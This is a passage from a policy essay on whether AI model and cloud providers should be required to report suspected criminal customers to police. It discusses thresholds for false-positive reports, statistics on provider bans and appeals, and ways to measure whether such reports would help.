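If a report cost $50 and the fine were $600,000, the provider would report anyone with more than a 1 in 12,000 chance of being an offender. In the earlier example, the detector produced about 10,100 alerts, 95 of them genuine, so each flagged customer had about a 1 in 106 chance of being an offender. The provider would report all of them, and the police would have to find the 95. Even if the government discovered and punished only one missed offender in a hundred, the threshold would be 1 in 120, and reporting every flagged customer would still be cheapest.

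The law on child abuse material reduces this problem because it punishes only knowing and wilful failures to report. The material is also easier to identify. Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, and 84% came from matching files against digital fingerprints of known images (Anthropic, 2026). No such fingerprint exists for a plan to commit fraud or a suspicious question about chemistry, so someone has to judge what the customer meant.

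Anthropic's other figures give some idea of how often companies get this wrong. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the same six months, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About one appeal in ten succeeded, and other customers with a good case may not have appealed. Many of these bans were unrelated to crime, since Anthropic also bans users for breaking its terms or living in a country it doesn't serve. Customers can contest a ban because they know about it, but under rules like those for banks, they might never learn of a mistaken report, or might lose a cloud account their business depends on without finding out why.

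A reporting duty could cover only grave threats that a provider actually knows about, and protect reports made in good faith. It would resemble Article 18 and apply mainly to managed model services, because companies that rent out raw machines know little about their customers' work. To get many useful reports from those companies, the government would have to make them inspect that work, which would raise the constitutional objections to compelled searches.

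### Measuring whether reports would help

OpenAI's review of old alerts could provide the best early evidence on threats of violence. The company could publish how many accounts its new criteria would have referred to the police, and an independent body could check with the police how many of those users later committed serious violence. The case for a duty to report would be strong if a few hundred referrals included several attackers, but the police would struggle to act on tens of thousands of referrals that included only the one known attacker. The body should also count the attackers the criteria missed.

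European governments could publish the number of Article 18 reports they receive, how many led to an investigation and how many concerned people who had done nothing wrong. They could also break the figures down by type of service, since the duty applies to cloud companies as well as social networks. If raw compute providers almost never reported anyone, that would suggest a reporting duty without monitoring has little effect on them.

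For fraud and hacking, researchers could examine a few hundred solved cases in which offenders ran models on rented machines. They would need to establish what each provider knew before the first victim was harmed, and whether a report would have given the police time to act. If the first warning usually came from a victim, preserving records faster would help more than a new duty to report. If providers had often noticed clear signs but the Stored Communications Act prevented them from telling the police, Congress could widen the Act's exceptions without requiring providers to monitor customers.
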